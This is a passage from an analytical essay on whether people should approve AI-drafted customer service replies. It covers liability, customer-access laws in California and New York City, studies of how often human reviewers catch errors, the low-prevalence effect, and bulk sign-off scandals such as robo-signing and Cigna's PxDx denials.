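But human review can also weaken a company's legal defence. If a reviewer had the correct returns page on her screen and approved a false reply anyway, the customer's lawyer could call her careless, and employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The approval log might show that she spent two seconds on the reply. Reasonable care also doesn't necessarily require reviewing every reply before it is sent. Testing Air Canada's chatbot with twenty questions about bereavement fares might well have revealed the mistake before any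 customer saw it. Durman and colleagues advise companies to introduce compliance checks and "human oversight of AI outputs", which could include reviewing a sample.

Suppose 1% of the customers who receive a wrong reply from the invented retailer make a successful claim, for $500 each. Without review, a 4% defect rate produces 400 wrong replies and $2,000 in claims a day. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors, claims fall to $500. If proof of careful review also defeats a fifth of the remaining claims, they fall to $400. Of the $1,600 saved, $1,500 comes from catching errors and only $100 from the legal defence.

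If reviewers caught only 10% of errors and a defence of reasonable care still defeated a fifth of the claims, the defence would save more than catching the errors would. But a court would have less reason to accept that defence, because a review that misses 90% of errors is poor evidence of reasonable care.

So liability is mostly a reason for review that a low enough error rate would remove. If the retailer's defect rate fell to 0.1%, unreviewed replies would lead to only $50 of these claims a day, and it would make no sense to spend $10,000 on review to avoid them. A heater injury could cost far more than $500, but that is a reason to review safety messages in particular.

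Some laws leave even less room for a defence based on care. In October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules on automated customer service. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, relying on a technology would be no defence to violating any rule the department enforces. A business could still cite its human review, but if a false reply were itself a violation, the reviewers' care might affect only the penalty.

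### What attention a company owes its customers

Suppose a widow writes to a retailer to cancel an oven that her husband ordered the week before he died. Even if the model drafts a kind reply with the right refund and collection date, many people would feel that somebody at the company should have read her letter.

The argument behind that feeling is that in some situations people deserve to have another person consider what they wrote, as well as to get the right outcome. Software can't provide this, however well it writes, but having a person approve each reply ensures it.

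The premise about approval is the easiest to attack. Each of the invented retailer's 48 reviewers must approve about 208 drafts a day. A reviewer who has two minutes to compare a draft with the returns page focuses on the draft and may only skim the widow's letter. She also never learns that anyone read it. If the company owes her a person's attention, it would do better to send letters about a death to an employee who has time to write the reply. This escalation would not change how the other 9,990 or so messages are handled.

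A second objection is that customers who ask for a person often want something else. Brinsa describes an anonymous comment on New York's proposal from someone who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. The commenter didn't ask for a direct line to a person and would have been happy with voicemail. Samuel Levine, who heads the city's consumer department, also presents the proposal largely as a way to get results. In *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026), he complains of companies that use technology to "ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds, and avoid fixing building errors".

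Better software could remove much of that complaint. According to Brinsa, the city supports its proposal with a 2023 Gartner survey, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations for the customers who used them, but only 17% of billing disputes. Those figures are three years old, and a current model with permission to issue refunds might do much better. If it did, the case for human attention would apply only to people like the widow, who want more than a correct refund.

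Some customers would want a person to consider certain matters even after learning that the software makes fewer mistakes than a person does. They may be few, but accuracy data can't show that there are none. A company would have to ask its customers which matters those are.

### Why a right to reach a person is not a gate

Legislators who want to guarantee human attention have mostly given customers a way to ask for it. California's AB 1609 is the most developed example. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill, he said that customers deserve access to "a real human who can understand their situation" (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026).

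The final text of *AB 1609* (CalMatters, 2026) requires large businesses either to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of a request or to offer an appointment within one business day. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Businesses may not pass their chatbots off as human, but the law doesn't require anyone to read a chatbot's answer before the customer does.

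Sundaram reports that New York City's proposed rule covers systems that handle all or "substantially all" of the communication with a customer. According to Brinsa, the city would presume that a business was breaking the rule if its automated system offered no way to reach a person, though the business could try to rebut this. A simple step such as pressing 0 would put the customer in a queue. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative such as an email address or a callback. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) still listed the rule as a proposal on 17 November, two days before its public hearing.

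| | California AB 1609 | New York City proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any doing business in the city |
| What brings in a person | The customer's request | The customer's request |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each further violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each further violation, plus restitution |
| Status | Law since 28 September 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Proposed on 20 October 2026 |

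The California law starts in January, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Public prosecutors will enforce it, and customers can't sue under it.

Neither measure protects the customer with the gas heater, who may have bought another heater by the time she learns that the refund was promised by mistake. Human review before sending could have stopped that reply, but it would not help a customer whose problem the company has misunderstood three times and who needs to explain it to a person.

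According to Brinsa, New York's proposal would make it a deceptive practice for a business to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give customers irrelevant or incorrect information. A business could avoid this by reviewing replies, but it could also do so by using a better model.

A review gate might even take a company outside the New York proposal. If an employee approves every reply, the company could argue that technology no longer handles substantially all of the communication. The argument would be stronger if the employee rewrote many of the drafts than if they approved them at a glance.

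Reaching a person also does not guarantee that the person can help. California defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support. The law does not require the agent to have the power to grant a refund, or stop the agent from reading out an answer drafted by AI. Brinsa warns that a business can simply have "staffed the dead end". Reviewers similarly lack authority if they cannot reject a draft.

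Business groups objected to the California bill's time limits. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an early version that allowed only five minutes. Later amendments relaxed the limits, but CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, still argued that fixed limits would make agents rush and so make more errors. The final law addresses part of this objection through its good-faith standard and by letting a busy company book a call for the next day.

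The objection matters more if the same employees answer calls and review drafts. Suppose 3% of the invented retailer's 10,000 daily customers ask to talk to a person, and each conversation takes ten minutes. That is 50 hours of work a day, or about seven people, compared with 48 for reviewing every draft. If the retailer takes those seven from the review team, it can offer both review and a person to talk to, but the remaining 41 reviewers have about 103 seconds to look for mistakes in each draft instead of 120.

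## How often reviewers catch errors in machine drafts

The calculations so far are based on reviewers catching 60% or 75% of defective drafts. In studies of people checking machine-written text, the share caught ranges from about 25% to more than 90%. It depends on the kind of error, what the reviewer can check the text against, and probably how often errors occur.

### Four planted errors in 18 replies

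The closest test of human review for written replies is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

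PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician caught all four. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal with each error, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least 65% missed each error. At least a fifth of the physicians therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit is weak evidence that a reviewer found the error.

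Nineteen of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. A hospital that relied on such a survey would have concluded that its review process was working.

The study is small. Five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis, and the 95% confidence interval for that catch rate runs from about 11% to 47%. The study also tested only four errors, which can't represent everything that goes wrong in drafts. The patients were fictitious, and physicians may take more care when a careless approval could harm someone. But the test was also easier than real work in some ways. The physicians reviewed 18 drafts, compared with about 208 a day for each reviewer at the invented retailer, and 22% of the physicians' drafts were faulty.

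Every physician saw a draft with every message, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one. It does measure how often reviewers catch errors, which is the rate the break-even formula uses. If reviewers catch 33% of errors instead of 60%, a $1 review of drafts whose errors cost $50 each breaks even at a defect rate of about 6% instead of 3.3%.

### Where review removed most of the errors

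*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports a much better result, with human review reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed the dictation, and no language model was involved. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one error that could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note.

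Two people reviewed each note. First, a professional transcriptionist whose whole job was to correct the text did so with the recording, which cut the share of notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%. Then the doctor reviewed and signed the note, which cut the share to 7.8%. The number of significant errors fell from 468 to 41 and then to 21. The transcriptionists therefore removed 91% of the errors, and the doctors' sign-off, the step most like a review gate, removed about half of the rest.

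Clinicians also seem to avoid many bad drafts when they are free to ignore them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,570 drafts at Stanford. They counted 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 that they didn't. The used drafts were less likely to greet the patient by the wrong name or to include another patient's data. However, a language model labelled the errors, and its labels exactly matched a physician's in only half of the 100 messages checked. Clinicians also used just 8% of the drafts, and a reviewer who must clear one every two minutes can't be that selective.

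Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected two more catch rates, both for omissions.

| Reviewers | What they checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | AI replies to patients | About 33% |
| Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | Dictated notes, with the recording | 91% of significant errors |
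| Doctors (Zhou and colleagues) | The same notes after correction | 49% of the significant errors that remained |
| Clinicians (cited by Fox and colleagues) | Text with the source document alongside | 50% of omissions |
| 12 radiologists (cited by Fox and colleagues) | Text with missing words | 62% of omissions on average, from 42% to 92% |

All of these people work in medicine. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that there is no body of evidence on how likely lawyers are to catch AI errors. A public database lists more than 2,290 failures involving invented legal material. A person can find a made-up case by looking up the citation, so many of those who filed this material probably never checked it. The database can't provide a catch rate, because nobody has counted the invented cases that lawyers removed before filing.

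A support agent who checks a refund offer against a one-page returns policy has an easier job than a doctor who must recognise ketoacidosis, and might well catch more than a third of errors. A company would need to measure its agents' catch rate to know.

### Trust, anchoring and fluent prose

Automation bias makes a reviewer check less because the software is usually right. For example, she might approve a refund without opening the returns page. Biro and colleagues suspected something like this, since complacency grows with a system's reliability and 14 of their 18 drafts were sound. In the 2023 study that Assemblymember Bonta cited, a biased model made clinicians less accurate, but this is better evidence that bad machine advice misleads people.

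The error rate reviewers expect may affect how much they check as much as the errors they have already seen. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test with AI models as reviewers. When the researchers told the models that 3% of the material was wrong, although the true figure was 30%, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When given the true figure, they looked something up in every review. People may react differently, but a manager who tells reviewers that a new model is 99% accurate could be giving them a reason to stop checking.

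Reviewers can also anchor on a draft, meaning it becomes the starting point for their own thinking, even if they distrust the software. A doctor who reads a draft reply about stomach viruses asks whether its advice on stomach viruses is right, when she should be asking what is wrong with the child. A junior colleague's draft could have the same effect. Anchoring could explain why some physicians in Biro's study edited a faulty draft but left the error in, although a physician who didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed would have done the same.

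Errors are harder to notice in fluent prose. In the dictated notes, the software turned "serial high resolution anoscopy" into "cereal high resolution anoscopy", which any doctor would notice. But it also turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", which is a normal clinical sentence. Language models mostly make errors of the second kind. O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

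Doctors also signed notes with clearly marked gaps, so good prose can't be the whole explanation for the errors they left in. Where transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 of the 217 signed notes, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. Those doctors either hadn't read the notes properly or had no time to fix them.

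### Omissions

When a draft omits something, such as the instruction to air the room before relighting a heater, the reviewer has no text to check. The clinicians and radiologists in the table still found half or more of the omissions, so Williams goes too far in concluding that reviewing the output can't uncover them even in principle. He writes of a missed precedent or fact in a legal draft that "the only way to find it is to redo the work". But the reviewers in the table had either the source document or a sentence with an obvious gap. The reviewer of the heater reply has neither, unless the instruction is on the handbook page in front of her.

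It isn't clear that people catch fewer omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of each, but with four errors and 20 physicians, the study could have detected only a large difference.

AI reviewers are clearly worse at catching omissions than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and measured how often they scored the faulty note lower, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

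The Stanford drafts suggest that clinicians also miss omissions. The drafts they used had fewer errors overall than those they left unused, but failures to send the patient for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts, and missing advice on what to do if symptoms got worse was 0.4 points more common. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so these differences come from a few messages, and I would not put much weight on them alone.

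Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite. A company that tests its reviewers only with false statements may learn nothing about how well they catch the largest group of mistakes.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

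Later studies found the effect in experts and outside the laboratory. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but they missed fewer when they reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half of them had cancer.

How rare each type of target is also matters. Players of a baggage-screening game who had to look for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who corrects wrong deadlines every day might therefore still overlook a missing gas warning, an error she sees once a year.

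*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that the rarity of targets changes how much evidence people want before they report one, but has no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from harmless items.

An invented example shows how this lowers the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion varies from draft to draft along a bell curve, and averages two standard deviations higher for defective drafts than for sound ones. If she stops every draft above the midpoint between the two averages, she catches 84% of the defective drafts and wrongly stops 16% of the sound ones. If she raises her threshold by one standard deviation, she catches 50% and wrongly stops 2.3%, even though her ability to tell defective drafts from sound ones hasn't changed.

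Raising the threshold for stopping a draft can be sensible. With a defect rate of 0.5%, the invented retailer has 50 defective drafts a day and 9,950 sound ones. Reviewers would stop 42 defective drafts and about 1,580 sound ones at the lower threshold, compared with 25 and about 226 at the higher one. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore catch 17 more defective drafts a day but hold up about 1,350 more sound ones.

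The effect may be smaller at a review gate. These experiments tested visual search, which is a different task from checking a reply against a policy. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger effects. The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers of customer messages seldom find out. In some experiments where people classified items one by one without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect and led them to count more borderline items as targets. Reviewers who find few real errors might similarly start correcting matters of taste.

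Wandering attention may also cause reviewers to miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, reviewers might catch more errors with shorter shifts or more varied work.

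### What better drafts do to the value of the gate

Suppose the invented retailer's defect rate falls from 5% to 0.5% after it changes models, and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 40% because errors have become rare. All four figures and the $1 cost of each review are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts a day | 500 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers stop | 350 (3.5% of messages) | 20 (0.2%) |
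| Errors that reach customers | 150 (1.5%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| Review cost per error stopped | $29 | $500 |

Customers are better off, because only a fifth as many errors reach them. But reviewers stop far fewer errors for the same $10,000 a day, so the retailer now pays $500 for each error stopped instead of $29. Most of that increase comes from the better model. Even if the catch rate had stayed at 70%, reviewers would have stopped only 35 errors a day, at $286 each.

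Each of the 48 reviewers would see about one defective draft a day instead of about ten, so the work would feel different. A retailer that measured a 70% catch rate during a trial with a poor model could not assume that rate still applied.

For severe errors, the fall in the catch rate could determine whether review saves more than it costs. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains an error that would cost $20,000. If reviewers catch 92% of these errors, each $1 review saves $1.84 on average. If they catch only 27%, as the players did with the rarest items, it saves 54 cents, less than it costs. A company can't infer its own reviewers' catch rate from a screening game, but the gap is wide enough to make measuring that rate worthwhile.

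### Aids for reviewers

Showing the source next to the draft is the obvious way to help reviewers, and the transcriptionists who worked with a recording had the highest catch rate in the table. But they were also specialists correcting very faulty text, so the recording alone can't explain their catch rate. Using the source also takes time. In simulations that O´Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, which costs $2.25 at $30 an hour. Linking each claim in a draft to the relevant line of the handbook should reduce the searching, but it won't reveal omissions because only claims in the draft can have links.

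A list of required points could help reviewers catch omissions by giving them something to look for. Fox and colleagues improved their AI reviewers this way, by having the software list the facts established in the conversation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, compared with 8.3% for the best ordinary design, but still missed nearly two-thirds of them. The two flagged similar shares of the complete notes, 6.2% and 6.5% respectively.

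Human reviewers could use the same method. For a question about relighting a heater, the list might include airing the room and calling the emergency number if the smell of gas returns. Without a list, a reviewer could write down the main points of her own answer before opening the draft, which should also weaken anchoring. At 30 seconds a message, this would take the invented retailer 83 hours a day for all 10,000 messages, or 12 more reviewers, but less than two hours for the 200 gas messages. The company would need to test its own staff to learn whether, and by how much, this raises the catch rate.

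Software can also highlight suspicious passages. Chen and colleagues built a checker that compares each draft with up to five past replies by clinicians to similar messages. It correctly labelled 58% of the errors a physician had found, compared with 29% without the past replies. More than half of its labels still didn't match the physician's. A reviewer who followed such highlights would spend much of her time on false leads, and she might stop reading the unmarked passages. In Litvak's study, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93, but he didn't measure how often they flagged correct text.

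Most attempted remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into screening work did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

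*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports more success from adding known targets throughout a letter search and then giving people feedback. The benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the ones people were looking for. A company that tries this with seeded errors should therefore include missing safety warnings as well as wrong dates. It can also use the seeded errors to measure the catch rate. At the invented retailer, 200 seeded drafts a day would raise the share of defective drafts that reviewers see from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours, about one reviewer's working day.

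Adding a second reviewer is simpler but far more expensive. If two people each catch 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 64%. For the retailer with 50 defective drafts a day, the second review would catch 12 more errors for another $10,000, or about $833 each. The cost per error would probably be higher, because the second reviewer is likely to miss the same omissions as the first.

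## Who is answerable when one person approves thousands of drafts

An adult reading silently at a typical speed of 240 words a minute takes 37.5 seconds to read a 150-word draft. A reviewer who read for eight hours without a break would finish 768 drafts, but would have no time to open the returns page, read the customer's question or make corrections.

To check a draft, the reviewer also has to read the customer's message and the relevant part of the returns page. If those are 100 words each, she has 350 words to read in total, which takes 87.5 seconds and limits her to 329 drafts a day. At two minutes a draft, the pace assumed so far, she has about half a minute left to compare the three texts and decide.

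Suppose the invented retailer replaces its 48 reviewers with five and gives each a quota of 2,000 drafts a day. Each reviewer then has 14.4 seconds per draft, enough to read the first 58 words. If 4% of drafts contain an error that matters, each reviewer receives 80 of them a day. If she found all 80, correcting them at five minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, leaving 2.5 seconds for each of the other drafts.

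In practice she will approve nearly everything, including most of the errors, and the approval log will record her name beside each one.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

The argument for holding the reviewer responsible is that she approved the reply and was the last person who could have stopped it. This argument holds only if she knew of the error or could have known, had the time and information to check, and could refuse to approve without a penalty. At 200 drafts a day, all three may well be true. If a draft offered a refund on day 40, the returns page beside it gave a limit of 30 days, and she had two minutes to review it, she should have noticed the error.

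As volume rises, the reviewer runs out of time first. Beyond 329 drafts a day, she can't read everything she needs, and beyond 768 she can't even read all the drafts. She may still have the returns page on her screen, but she has no time to look at it. She therefore could not have known about most errors, except those that are obvious at a glance. She could not have known about some errors however slowly she worked, such as a deadline that the model copied from an outdated page.

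Her freedom to refuse disappears less visibly, because nobody has to threaten her. A rejection that takes five minutes uses up the time for 21 approvals, so a reviewer who rejects many drafts will miss her quota. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a similar pressure in software that lets staff approve with one click but requires several steps or a written justification to reject. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a harsher example from American medicine. Many states require doctors to consult software that scores a patient's risk of misusing controlled drugs. The software's maker insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

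Even a good reviewer will approve some errors. If she spends two minutes on each draft, she reviews 240 in eight hours, of which about ten are defective. If she catches 60% of those, she approves about four wrong replies a day. If she reviews 2,000 drafts a day, about 80 are defective, and if she catches only 10% of those, she approves 72. An approved error is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, especially when the quota is high.

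The reviewer is still responsible for what she controls. If she has two minutes for each draft and never looks at the returns page, she is to blame when a draft gives the wrong return deadline. If she ticks a box saying she has checked a draft when she hasn't, she has made a false statement, whatever her quota. If the quota was impossible, the manager who set it shares the blame.

The three premises can't all be true unless the reviewer has the time, knowledge, information and authority that make review meaningful. Crootof and colleagues use almost the same test, saying that a person needs "power, information, judgment, and time" to be legitimately held responsible.

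Official policies are vaguer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", a word none of the seven defines precisely.

Meaningful review makes it fair to hold a reviewer responsible, but she can still miss errors, as physicians in Biro's study did.

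### Blame without control

The reviewer with the impossible quota can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the reviewer protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and bought it.

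Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks before the accident about the clogged pipe that started it, and had kept the reactor running.

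A reviewer is in a similar position if she approves a false deadline because her copy of the handbook is out of date. She made a mistake, but someone else gave her the wrong information.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the software. She concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. Her examples show that crumple zones form, but not how often, and she writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

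Green argues that policies requiring human oversight encourage this shift of blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the software more responsible than the officers who used it.

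Green also argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms at all. This is less convincing for customer messages, because much of his evidence comes from predictions that can't be checked at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer can look up a refund deadline, and the transcriptionists who had a recording to check against did well. But his point about blame doesn't depend on people being bad at oversight. Even if reviewers caught most errors, he argues, requiring their approval would make it easier for leaders to avoid answering for their own decision to use a faulty system.

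He proposes that a government agency should first publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and should adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. A company has no voters to ask, but it could apply the first step by measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch at the speed it plans to require. A retailer that tested its reviewers at 14.4 seconds a draft would probably find that they miss too many errors.

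### What a reviewer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a person in an automated process and argue that lawmakers rarely specify which one they want. A reviewer who is useless in one role may do well in another. The table applies seven of these roles to the retailer's reviewer with a quota of 2,000.

| Role | What the reviewer needs | Can she do it in 14.4 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
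| Correct errors | Time, sources and power to change the reply | Rarely |
| Explain the decision | An understanding of the reasons for it | No |
| Treat the customer with dignity | Attention to the customer's message | No |
| Take responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time | Not fairly |
| Slow the system down | Only to be slower than the software | Yes |
| Show that the company has done something | Only to be there | Yes |
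| Keep a job for a person | Only to have the job | Yes |

A reviewer who approves thousands of drafts can fill only the roles that do least for the customer. One is slowing the system down, which limits how many wrong replies the company can send before someone notices a problem. A cap on automatic replies per hour would do the same without a reviewer.

Human review can improve a very bad system and still leave it bad. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44% were wrong when a person had reviewed the case. Review may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

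A defender of the review gate can reply that a named approver is useful even when she catches few errors. Managers know that an error can be traced to their team, which gives them a reason to care, and customers have someone to appeal to. This is plausible if the approver is senior enough to change the quota or the software, but much less plausible if she earns $30 an hour and can't reverse a decision, and the company can blame and replace her without changing anything else.

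### Robo-signing

American banks used mass sign-off long before language models. In many states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it usually supports its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who has checked the loan records. During the foreclosure crisis that began in the late 2000s, banks had employees sign huge numbers of affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

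Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. He also testified that he lacked personal knowledge of the facts he was swearing to. After his testimony became widely known in September 2010, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures too.

In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The companies had to give employees reasonable time to verify sworn documents, stop paying volume bonuses that encouraged haste, and regularly check a sample of their affidavits. The founder of DocX, a contractor whose staff had forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents, went to prison for five years.

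Under the argument from approval, it would be unfair to blame Stephan for a wrong balance, because he did not have time to check each loan properly. But he swore that he had personal knowledge when he knew he hadn't checked, and that oath was wrong even if the borrower had stopped paying and every figure was correct.

An employee who approves a refund reply is not making a sworn statement, so her approval is usually less serious than one. The two are more alike when the company tells customers or a regulator that a person checks every reply. If reviewers have 14.4 seconds per reply, that claim is misleading even if all 10,000 replies that day are correct.

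### Cigna's bulk denials

The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each medical claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that when a claim did not match the list, a company doctor could reject it without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They signed the rejections in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

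One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. That would take her about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but about four years of full-time work at four minutes per claim.

None of the three premises holds for doctors who worked this way. They could not have known that a patient needed a test, because they did not see the file and had no time to look. Refusing would also have been difficult, because Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these claims they had cleared. A later story by the same two outlets, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, reports that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors told a colleague they couldn't do the job well in that time.

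Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

Having a named approver did not help Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. The medical director who signed the refusal letter did not know his case. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. He got his money because he had a right to an outside review, which he would have had even if no doctor had signed the first letter. Few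 patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna rather than its individual doctors. On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. He dismissed all the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed the claims of three of the six patients because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. He allowed the patients to amend their complaint and did not rule on whether Cigna had acted unlawfully.

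In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". The case was still in progress in August 2026. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were to give evidence jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

In both scandals, legal action has mainly targeted companies and the people who ran them. This fits Elish's explanation of the Therac-25. Testimony and internal records showed how fast people were signing, which made it hard to blame one careless employee. A single wrong refund will rarely lead to such an inquiry. The employer holds the approval log and can discipline the reviewer without anyone outside asking what her quota was.

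PxDx also differs from a language model in that it applied a fixed list. A doctor could in principle have examined each rule and then approved thousands of identical matches, although that would still have ignored anything unusual about a patient. Generated replies can each contain a different error, so a reviewer who checks 50 of them learns little about whether the next one is wrong. But every PxDx case awaiting a signature was a refusal that saved Cigna money. The retailer's drafts include refunds as well as refusals, so approving them unread does not always favour the company.

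### Remedies

A cap on volume is the easiest remedy to enforce. If a proper check takes two minutes, nobody should approve more than 240 drafts in eight hours. The retailer would then need at least 42 reviewers instead of five. A cap gives reviewers enough time to check each draft but doesn't ensure that they do, and a single cap works only when drafts are similarly difficult to check. A company should set the cap by timing careful reviewers on real messages, not by dividing the day's messages by the number of reviewers it can afford.

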